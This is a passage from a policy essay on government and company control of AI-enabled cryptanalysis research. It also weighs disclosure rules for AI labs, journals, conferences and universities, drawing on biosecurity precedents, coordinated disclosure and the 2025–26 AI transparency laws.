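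On 8 December the NSA said it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. It said it was helping AI companies defend themselves against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), another Reuters story, treats the statement as an apparent answer to the reports about pauses and new rules. But DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA didn't say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their research. The agency could have asked for a pause in one field and still believe that it isn't slowing technology in general.

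### Government review of unreleased models

On 6 December, VandeHei claimed more broadly that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". He named no source, model or company, so outsiders can't check the claim.

In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, and that it had a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The official didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

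If VandeHei is right, the programme is not really voluntary, at least for the models officials turned down. It would also be hard to challenge, since a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government may withhold a model without complaining. VandeHei approves of the arrangement and thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models properly.

### Anthropic's limits on cryptographic research

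By 8 December Anthropic had changed its usage policy to forbid customers from using Claude to develop new or better ways of breaking widely used codes, or to solve the mathematical problems those codes rely on. The cryptographer Grubbs (2026) quotes the new terms in the essay *Un cri de cœur chiffré*. They cover attacks on post-quantum standards as well as older ones, and apply even to customers whom Anthropic has vetted for security work. Customers may still use Claude to add encryption to an app or look for bugs in cryptographic code.

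Anthropic expects the limits to affect fewer than 0.006% of sessions on Opus, one of its main models. But few of Claude's users are cryptographers. If research on breaking codes makes up 0.005% of sessions, Anthropic could block all of it and stay within its estimate. The company also warned that the limits might block some permitted work, including the design of new codes and research in number theory.

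In July Anthropic had worked with academics on CryptanalysisBench, a set of ciphers for testing how well AI models break codes. Anthropic wanted outsiders to study this ability, but under the new limits they may have trouble testing it in Anthropic's own models. CIRG had asked for more collaboration on attacking post-quantum codes only eight days before Grubbs wrote about the change.

### The case for government authority

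Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" in a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He said the government was right to decide how companies should do this research and "who sees what when". Two days later Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed that the government might keep certain dangerous AI capabilities, including the ability to break encryption, for its own institutions and national laboratories. According to Grubbs, he also wanted the government to test advanced models and wanted cloud companies to verify who their customers are.

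There is a good argument against letting each company decide for itself whether to publish. An attack on a widely used cipher could expose messages that people sent years ago, and the company that published it couldn't undo the damage. Intelligence agencies may also know which countries have been recording encrypted traffic and could use the attack to read it, while the company probably doesn't know this. A further reason is the unilateralist's curse. If several companies find the same attack, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides to publish, even if the others rightly judge that too dangerous.

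The risk of theft strengthens the argument for a pause. A company could keep a method unpublished and still lose it to a foreign spy, who would then have an advantage that other countries' defenders didn't know about. A pause would reduce this risk because a method that hasn't been found can't be stolen. Even a year's delay could give banks and governments valuable time to replace their old encryption.

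This supports temporary control over particular attacks on codes in use. It gives much less support to permanent government control of the whole field, because the danger from publishing an attack on elliptic curves falls as people stop using them. Altman and Smith also speak for companies that are more likely than a university or a small competitor to get permission to continue.

### The case against restriction

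Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research Americans couldn't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. But the 90 days refer to general ability. A Chinese laboratory might be much further behind in code-breaking, or not behind at all if it has better unreleased models.

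Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the theory of cryptography, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing attacks on codes in use. But she objects to slowing the research itself, because people come to trust codes that survive attacks (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but her argument doesn't depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement to defend testing their models' code-breaking abilities, although both had reportedly paused such work.

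Her distinction removes much of the case for control, because the companies could keep looking for weaknesses, warn the public about them and withhold the methods until people have switched. It doesn't address the fear of theft, since the companies would still have to store what they found.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026) that limiting the search for weaknesses could leave Americans more exposed. He cites the Clipper chip and Dual EC, both of which the NSA helped to design and in which outsiders found serious flaws. These examples are good reasons not to let the NSA be the only judge of which codes are safe, but they are weaker evidence for publishing attack methods immediately. An attack on elliptic curves might let people read users' messages, which Blaze's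 paper on Clipper did not.

Grubbs is more worried about the limits on models than about the secrecy of particular findings. Engineers have to identify vulnerable systems and design replacements, and he thinks AI would be enormously useful for both. Badly designed limits could therefore slow the migration that the NSA wants. He expects Google and other large companies to negotiate exceptions while start-ups and independent researchers go without. He also fears that the NSA could win the next fight over cryptography "without firing a shot", as young cryptographers gradually go abroad or take jobs at AI companies, where much of their work will be secret.

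Grubbs's evidence is still thin. Colleagues have told him that models refused to help with ordinary research that they would have helped with weeks earlier, but he gives no count, and the limits were new when he wrote. Anthropic could narrow them or let academics apply for access. His long-term predictions depend on whether it does, and on whether other companies adopt similar limits.

### What has changed since 1977

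When an NSA employee warned cryptographers in 1977 that publishing might be illegal, the agency had little control over them. The important ideas came from universities, and thousands of people had already requested the report on RSA. In 2026 the most capable models belong to a few companies that want government contracts and permission to sell abroad. According to VandeHei, at least three of them told the government about their progress before the public knew. The Public Cryptography Study Group needed months of meetings to persuade researchers to submit their papers voluntarily, whereas the NSA can now reach much of the field by talking to a handful of executives.

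A secret is easier to keep, at least from the public, when there are so few people to deal with, but foreign spies also know where to look. The NSA emphasised that danger in its own statement. If a government concentrated the research further, for example in national laboratories, those laboratories would become even more attractive targets.

Outside researchers also now depend on AI companies for their tools. In the 1970s a mathematician could work on codes with paper and an ordinary computer, and no one could take those away. Some can still work this way, but they may not keep up with a model that improved on two years of expert review in 60 hours. AI lets a researcher with $100,000 and little specialist training do work that used to take an expert, but only while the company allows it. Limits on models can prevent a discovery, whereas the NSA in the 1970s could at most discourage researchers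 from publishing one.

Open-weight models offer a way around such limits, since the best are only months behind the closed ones. Once someone has downloaded the weights, neither the developer nor the NSA can stop them from using the model to study encryption. But the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so strict American limits could leave American academics relying on them to test the encryption that protects American banks.

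Rediscovery also seems to happen faster. GCHQ had public-key encryption to itself for about six years before Diffie and Hellman published the idea. Anthropic and OpenAI both found weaknesses within "recent months", but didn't say whether they had found the same ones. If they had, neither had its finding to itself for long; if not, there may be several more for other laboratories to discover. A laboratory elsewhere might take longer, though the December announcements have given it a reason to look.

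Anthropic and OpenAI chose not to publish the exact dates of the discoveries. Those dates would help outsiders estimate how long secrecy can protect organisations that are still migrating. A gap of two weeks between the discoveries would suggest that a third laboratory could find the weaknesses before most organisations finish. A gap of several months would make withholding the methods look more useful.

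## Disclosure rules for AI companies and universities

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided what to withhold after consulting the government. They didn't say when the secrecy would end or whether anyone could challenge it. A standing rule could settle such questions beforehand. Biology journals adopted one in 2003, and AI conferences began reviewing papers for ethical problems in 2020, so both have a record to examine.

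### Biology journals since 2003

In January 2003 journal editors met scientists and officials to discuss papers that terrorists might use. In *Dual-use results and scientific journals*, a talk he gave as editor of *Nature*, Campbell (2005) recalled that the officials weren't asking for new restrictions, but everyone knew Congress might act. The editors agreed that if a paper's potential harm outweighed its benefits, the authors should change it or the journal shouldn't publish it.

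Journals have hardly ever used their power to reject papers on security grounds. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) reports that only 3 of a sample of 16,000 manuscripts sent to the American Society for Microbiology's journals received an extra biosecurity review. The publisher of *Nature* identified 28 papers with dual-use potential among 74,000 biology submissions between 2005 and 2008, and rejected none of them for that reason. Campbell said that the microbiology journals had also given more than 500 papers on listed dangerous agents a first check by two senior editors, and had withheld none.

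One hard case came in 2005, when two researchers calculated how many people might die if someone put botulinum toxin in the American milk supply. Health officials said they had advised against publication, but the researcher who had consulted them said he never got their answer. The officials contacted the publisher only after hearing from a reporter. The journal briefly delayed the paper, talked to the government and then published it.

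These figures probably understate what the journals changed. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, editors have persuaded authors to remove or alter details on several occasions, but there is no public count of these changes. *Nature* had no system for warning other journals about a paper it had refused on security grounds, so the author could send it elsewhere. Authors can also post a paper on a preprint server, a website for papers that no journal has reviewed yet. In an analysis cited by *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, 68% of these servers screened papers in some way.

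Many life-science journals had no written policy on dual-use papers. *One Study, Two Paths* describes a survey of 400 journals, of which 155 replied. About 12 had a policy, and about 9 had reviewed a dual-use paper in the previous five years. One editor seemed to think a "dual-use policy" meant using two methods of peer review.

Either dangerous papers are very rare or editors seldom recognise them. Rappert notes that the United States increased its biodefence research by billions of dollars after 2001, which should have produced more papers of concern. Several scientific bodies also warned that most biologists hadn't thought about how others might misuse their work. Imperiale and Casadevall both spent nine years on the board that wrote the official definition of research of concern. In *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018), they write that the definition covers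 research whose misuse scientists can "reasonably" anticipate, and that most authors and editors aren't equipped to judge this.

### Ethics review at AI conferences

Technical reviewers at NeurIPS can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. In 2021 they flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and rejected one because the authors couldn't have made the necessary changes in time. The flags covered concerns ranging from plagiarism to human rights, so 265 isn't a count of dangerous papers. But the reviewers found that some authors had described attacks on systems in public use without properly warning the organisations responsible.

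The flags were also inconsistent. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers that year. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but they agreed on only 3. Flagging at random would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the committees did better than chance, but either could easily have missed a dangerous paper.

NAACL, a conference on language technology, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021. NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* explains that most of the papers' authors had to clarify how they had treated the people they studied.

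Reviewers have since raised many more concerns, with little effect on the research. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), where ethics flags rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. They found 446 flagged papers that did not get into ICLR and were later resubmitted or published elsewhere. Of these, 217 had no changes related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had different methods or procedures.

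Authors often promised changes while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those changes after a rejection. Nishi and colleagues couldn't count researchers who abandoned a project after a flag, so they may have missed some of the review's effect. They recommend that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, and that conferences review risky projects before researchers collect data.

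Conference review comes too late to keep a finding secret, since many AI researchers post their papers online before or during the review. It can improve a paper or discourage careless habits, but it can't withdraw a method after thousands of people have downloaded the paper.

AI researchers seem to accept pre-publication review. In the survey reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 59% of 524 researchers supported it for work that might do harm. While 84% thought researchers must always share a general description of their methods, only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. The survey dates from 2019, and only 17% of the people invited took part. Support may also depend on who refuses publication. According to *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, polls show that most researchers don't want editors to reject a paper because reviewers doubt that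 its findings are socially acceptable.

### Publishing part of a finding

Some rules avoid a choice between full publication and silence. Each has worked in some cases and failed in others.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, practises coordinated disclosure. It tells the software's maker about a flaw, waits 90 days, and then publishes the details even if the maker hasn't released a patch. The deadline stops a company from delaying a patch indefinitely, but it can be too rigid. In January 2015 the team published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the patch. Microsoft objected, and the next month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for patches that were nearly ready.

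Ninety days wasn't enough to fix Spectre, a flaw in the design of most modern processors that Project Zero reported to chip makers in June 2017. The companies agreed to keep Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, secret until 9 January 2018. Outsiders noticed unexplained changes to the Linux operating system, whose programmers work in public, and began to guess the reason. The companies had to announce the flaws on 3 January, before some repairs were ready. A weakness in a widely used code would be even harder to fix, because thousands of organisations would have to replace the code and no single company could repair it.

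OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. It announced the model on 14 February 2019 but released only the smallest of four versions, then a larger one in May and another in August. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own version of the largest model, which they thought anyone could train for about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released its own largest version on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

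The delay gave researchers time to study how to detect machine-written text. But after August OpenAI no longer controlled when people could get a model of that size. We can't tell whether the delay prevented any harm, because the full release didn't cause the wave of fake news that OpenAI had feared. A staged release is easier to judge if the developer says beforehand what evidence would lead it to stop or continue the release.

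Structured access gives the developer more control over a model. From 2020, for example, OpenAI offered GPT-3 only through an online service. Structured access also lets the developer withdraw a model that others depend on. On 20 March 2023 OpenAI told users that it would shut off Codex, a model for writing programs, three days later. About 100 academic papers had used Codex, and nobody could repeat their experiments without it. After researchers protested, OpenAI agreed to keep it available to them.

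Access also comes with conditions. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) points out that many AI products' terms of service forbid or discourage the work needed to find their flaws, and that developers have told some researchers to remove parts of their findings. Structured access is therefore a poor check on the company that grants it.

A laboratory can also publish a result without the method or data that would let others use it. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a paper on a new botulinum toxin that available treatments seemed unable to stop. The paper left out the toxin's genetic sequence, which would have let anyone with standard laboratory skills make it. According to Imperiale and Casadevall, this also kept other scientists from checking the claim or starting work on a treatment. Later tests showed that existing treatments did work. Withholding the sequence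 was reasonable given what the editors knew, but it prolonged the false alarm.

A laboratory can sometimes prove a result without releasing the code behind it. On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, showed that they had broken SHA-1, a hash function that programs used to check whether a file was genuine. They published two different documents with the same SHA-1 output, which should have been infeasible to produce, and said they would withhold their code for 90 days. Anyone could verify the claim in seconds. But the published pair gave away a usable part of the attack, and within days outsiders had worked out how to reuse it to make other matching documents. Someone also added the two files to the code repository for WebKit, the software behind Apple's Safari browser, which broke the repository.

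Outsiders could test an attack on public-key encryption more safely by creating 20 new key pairs and giving the laboratory only the public halves. If the laboratory returned all 20 private keys, it would have shown that its attack works without revealing the method. This is possible only if the laboratory has enough computing power to run the attack. For other claims, it could use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a reader verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. The statement has to be precise enough for a computer to check, so "this program breaks that cipher in fewer than 2^60 steps" is a better candidate than "this training method will make AI research much faster". Competitors would still learn from even a perfect proof that searching for the method is worth their money.

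### What the law makes companies disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. In the European Union, companies can choose to follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

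| Rule | What the public sees | What officials also see | Time limit for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's plan for managing catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model | Summaries of the risks from models the company uses internally | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act | The company's safety plan | Reports of safety incidents | 72 hours |
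| EU code | Summaries of the safety plan and model reports, where these help to manage the risk | The plan itself and a full report on each of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its research methods. They help outsiders detect danger but do little to help competitors catch up, which is probably the right priority when an ability is dangerous. They also leave a large gap. If a company discovers how to break a common form of encryption and nobody has been hurt, SB 53 doesn't clearly require it to tell anyone.

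SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Most secrecy systems have required less. But the company initially decides what to redact, and outsiders who suspect it redacted too much have no right to see the original.

Companies object that overlapping rules produce paperwork without making anyone safer. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. Other critics complain that companies write their own safety plans, so a cautious company can get into trouble for breaking a strict promise while a careless one easily keeps a weak promise. A legal minimum would reduce that problem, but legislators would have to update it as models changed.

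### Designing a review

A company that decides alone which findings to withhold can hide a method from its competitors and call this safety, while a codebreaking agency may prefer to leave a flaw unrepaired. A panel on which neither has a majority would reduce both problems. Imperiale and Casadevall have argued for a national board to advise journals. Researchers might also cooperate more readily with such a panel. In the 2019 survey, they rated non-governmental scientific organisations above 2 out of 3 for trustworthiness. Those working in the United States gave the American military only 0.73, compared with 1.56 from the American public.

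The main objection to a panel is that every new member might leak the finding. Members would need security clearances to see an agency's evidence, and officials decide who gets a clearance, so an agency could still influence the membership. The panel should decide by majority, because giving each member a veto would block too many harmless papers.

Whoever asks for a delay should give written reasons. The secrecy order George Davida received in 1978 gave none, so he couldn't argue with it. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) describes a milder version of the problem. Reviewers flagged 115 papers in the conference's main programme without choosing a category of concern, so the organisers had to read all of them. They found no apparent ethical problem in 103.

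An agency's reasons for restricting a paper can reveal the secret they are meant to protect. For example, a reader who is told "This paper would expose the cipher in our submarines" learns which cipher to attack. The agency could give the panel its full reasons and the author a shorter version, but the author would then have to answer an argument without having read all of it.

A review deadline gives an agency little reason to hurry unless the author is free to publish once it passes. Under the National Science Foundation's 60-day clause of 1980, grant holders had to keep waiting after the deadline only if officials had decided in time. An agency facing a short deadline might object to everything it hasn't finished reading, so it should have to defend each objection.

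Authors also need a way to appeal to someone outside the agency that objected. The Public Cryptography Study Group offered one in 1981, but the government appointed the whole panel. A better panel might include people chosen by scientific societies and the legislature. Appeals take time, though, and the delay helps whichever side wants to prevent publication.

Secrecy should end on a fixed date unless someone justifies renewing it. Without that requirement, renewal can become automatic, as it did for secrecy orders under the national emergency President Truman declared. But with a fixed date, attackers would know when to expect the details, and some equipment may still be vulnerable by then. The panel could instead end secrecy after a measurable event, such as the replacement of 90% of the affected devices, with a final deadline in case the owners never replace that many.

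The last safeguard is an annual count of findings withheld, requests received, appeals won and secrets released. Rappert argues that reviews have identified so little research of concern partly because information about their outcomes is lacking. Voluntary reporting probably won't supply that information. For *The Biorisk Management Casebook*, Greene, Brink and colleagues (2023) asked 33 organisations how they manage biological risks, but could complete case studies with only nine. They found that organisations with established practices rarely write them down and are reluctant to describe them in public.

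Publishing the number of withheld findings can also reveal sensitive information. If only three companies do advanced code-breaking research, a spy can learn a good deal from the entry "one cryptographic finding withheld". *Biosecurity Dual Use Screening*, a proposal for screening biology papers, concedes that a list of work the experts thought dangerous would similarly save a less skilled attacker from having to search for it. Yearly totals across many companies and broad subjects would reveal less, but they would also make it harder for outsiders to notice one company that withheld far more than the rest.

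### Screening a whole conference

Wallerstein reported in 1982 that the NSA had found security implications in two of about 46 cryptography papers, or 4.3%. NeurIPS received 21,575 valid submissions to its main programme in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). At the NSA's rate, reviewers would flag about 938 of them (21,575 × 2/46).

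In 2021 the conference gave each flagged paper two ethics reviewers, who read four or five papers each. At the same workload, 938 papers would need about 417 reviewers (938 × 2 ÷ 4.5). Recruiting that many is possible, since NeurIPS (2023) recruited 396 ethics reviewers. But these reviewers would need to understand weapons, code-breaking or computer attacks as well as AI, and far fewer people do.

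The estimate depends heavily on which record we use:

| Rate | Share flagged | Papers flagged out of 21,575 | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology, 3 of 16,000 | 0.02% | 4 | 2 |
| *Nature*'s publisher, 28 of 74,000 | 0.04% | 8 | 4 |
| NeurIPS ethics flags in 2023, main programme | 3.2% | 690 | 307 |
| NSA, 2 of 46 | 4.3% | 938 | 417 |

Two papers out of 46 is also a tiny sample. The standard 95% confidence interval for the rate is 0.5% to 15%, or about 110 to 3,200 papers. And the NSA cared about cryptography, while most AI papers have no obvious connection with security, so the true share is probably much closer to the biology journals' rates.

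Finding the papers would take more work than reviewing them. At one hour of expert time per submission, the first check would take 21,575 hours, and the conference would need about 63 people working full time to finish within 60 days. An AI system could do much of this reading, but the organisers would have to trust it with thousands of unpublished ideas.

Most of the flags would also be wrong. Suppose ten of the submissions are dangerous, and the first check catches 80% of dangerous papers and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones. It would flag 8 dangerous papers and about 863 harmless ones, and miss 2 dangerous papers. Reviewers who find nothing wrong with more than 99% of the flagged papers they read may soon stop looking carefully.

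Screening only accepted papers would reduce the work. According to Sokolov and Kogan's *NeurIPS 2026* (2026), NeurIPS accepted 7,896 papers for its main programme in 2026, which would give 343 flags at the NSA's rate. But a rejected paper can be just as dangerous, and its author will probably publish it elsewhere. It makes more sense to review a few risky subjects thoroughly, at the laboratory and before anyone posts a paper. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) similarly suggested that publication requirements should rise with the risk of the research.

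### One finding from discovery to publication

Imagine that an AI company's unreleased model finds a way to recover the secret key from a common type of electricity meter. There are 40 million of these meters, and an attacker with the keys could cut off people's power. Under a rule with the features above, the case might go like this:

1. **Day 0.** The company limits the details to 12 employees. It runs its report through a hash function and publishes the short output. Nobody can reconstruct the report from this, but when the company releases the report, anyone can confirm that the text existed on day 0. The researchers can therefore wait without losing credit to a competitor.
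2. **Day 3.** Two reviewers from outside the research team consider the parts of the finding separately. They recommend giving the meters' makers the full details, warning the public on day 90, and withholding the method and code for longer.
3. **Day 5.** The company tells the makers and the government's cyber-defence agency, and the makers start work on a repair.
4. **Day 20.** An intelligence agency telephones to ask for complete silence for two years, even towards electricity companies abroad. The company asks for a written request that names the parts to withhold, the reason and an end date. Meanwhile, it keeps the method secret but doesn't interrupt the repair.
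5. **Day 30.** The agency writes that a hostile state would use the attack against meters that nobody had repaired. It gives its evidence to an outside panel, which has 30 days to decide.
6. **Day 60.** The panel votes four to one to keep the method and code secret until day 365. It rejects silence towards foreign electricity companies, because they can't protect their customers from a danger they don't know about. If the agency still wants complete silence, it must ask a court for an order.
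7. **Day 90.** The company announces which meters are vulnerable and how to get the repair, but not how the attack works.
8. **Day 365.** The makers have repaired 85% of the meters, leaving 6 million exposed. The secrecy ends unless the agency convinces the panel to renew it.

The last decision is difficult. If five outside teams are searching for such a flaw, and each has a 12.7% chance of finding it in a year, there is about an even chance that at least one already has (1 − 0.873^5 = 49%). Renewing the secrecy would still protect the 6 million meters from less capable criminals. The panel might release an outline of the method, because other engineers need it to avoid the same mistake, and hold back the working code for another six months.

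The weak point is day 20, because an official can call the chief executive instead of sending a letter, and a company that depends on government contracts may agree without telling its own reviewers. A duty to record every request and report the annual total would discourage this. The duty would work better as a law that protects employees who report violations, because a company can quietly break its own internal policy.

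A company might also object that a competitor without such a rule could announce the same flaw on day 1 and take the credit. The company could use the dated record to support its own claim to credit. But the delay protects no one if the competitor publishes the method, so the leading companies would need to adopt similar rules.

### Universities

A university is less able than a large company to keep a finding secret, and has more to lose by trying. Its students need to publish to get degrees and jobs, and visitors, students and staff from many countries work in the same rooms. Many universities have therefore decided not to do secret research. Stanford adopted such a policy during the protests against the Vietnam War, while MIT keeps its classified work off the main campus, mostly at Lincoln Laboratory.

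A ban of this kind gives researchers a simple reason to refuse when an official asks for a favour. Its critics say it leaves dangerous work to companies and government laboratories, where fewer independent people can question it. A university can partly answer that objection by letting individual professors hold clearances and advise the government, as long as they do so away from their students. Those professors may have to submit their later writing for review.

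The ban also doesn't cover the hardest case, when an ordinary project unexpectedly produces something dangerous. A university could delay publication briefly, for example by 60 days, while the researchers warn the people who can fix the problem. It should name an office to handle these cases, so that a doctoral student who finds a flaw doesn't have to decide alone what to do. If the work has to stay secret for longer, the university should let the student graduate with a sealed thesis or a different project.

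Longer secrecy causes particular problems for foreign staff. A laboratory that agrees to keep a sensitive method secret may lose the fundamental research exemption from export rules, and may then need a licence to show the method to a foreign student. Students on temporary visas earn more than half of American doctorates in computer science, so a restriction could prevent some members of a research group from seeing methods that their colleagues use.

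Excluding foreigners from the start would avoid the licence problem but do more damage. The group would lose many of its best people, and a foreign student who goes home may continue the work outside the university's influence. Limiting access by task is fairer, since someone who doesn't need the attack code shouldn't have it, whatever their nationality. This won't satisfy an agency with specific evidence about one person, but the university can ask for that evidence instead of accepting a rule about a whole nationality.

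Grant terms deserve the most attention before the work begins, when a university can still refuse them. MIT objected to the National Science Foundation's 1980 clause and got different wording. A university today could accept a clause with a fixed review period, written reasons and freedom to publish if the sponsor doesn't answer. It should refuse one that lets the sponsor extend the review indefinitely or forbid publication. A famous university can negotiate more easily than a small one with few other sources of money, so a standard clause agreed by many universities would help the small ones most.

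Dependence on company models is harder to remove through negotiation. A researcher who tests a closed model needs the developer's permission, and the developer can change the model, close the researcher's account or ask to see the paper before publication. Universities could insist on contracts that give the company time to fix a flaw but no veto over the findings. They could also ask the company to keep old versions available so that others can repeat the experiments, and to promise not to punish researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

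Companies may refuse, sometimes for sound reasons. Running old models costs money, and someone who claims to be doing safety research may be looking for a way to misuse the model. Independent bodies could check applicants' identities and plans, which would be better than letting the company choose its own critics. For many questions, researchers can avoid the problem by running open-weight models on their own computers. These models are several months behind the newest systems, so they are more useful for studying how a method works than for testing what the newest systems can do.
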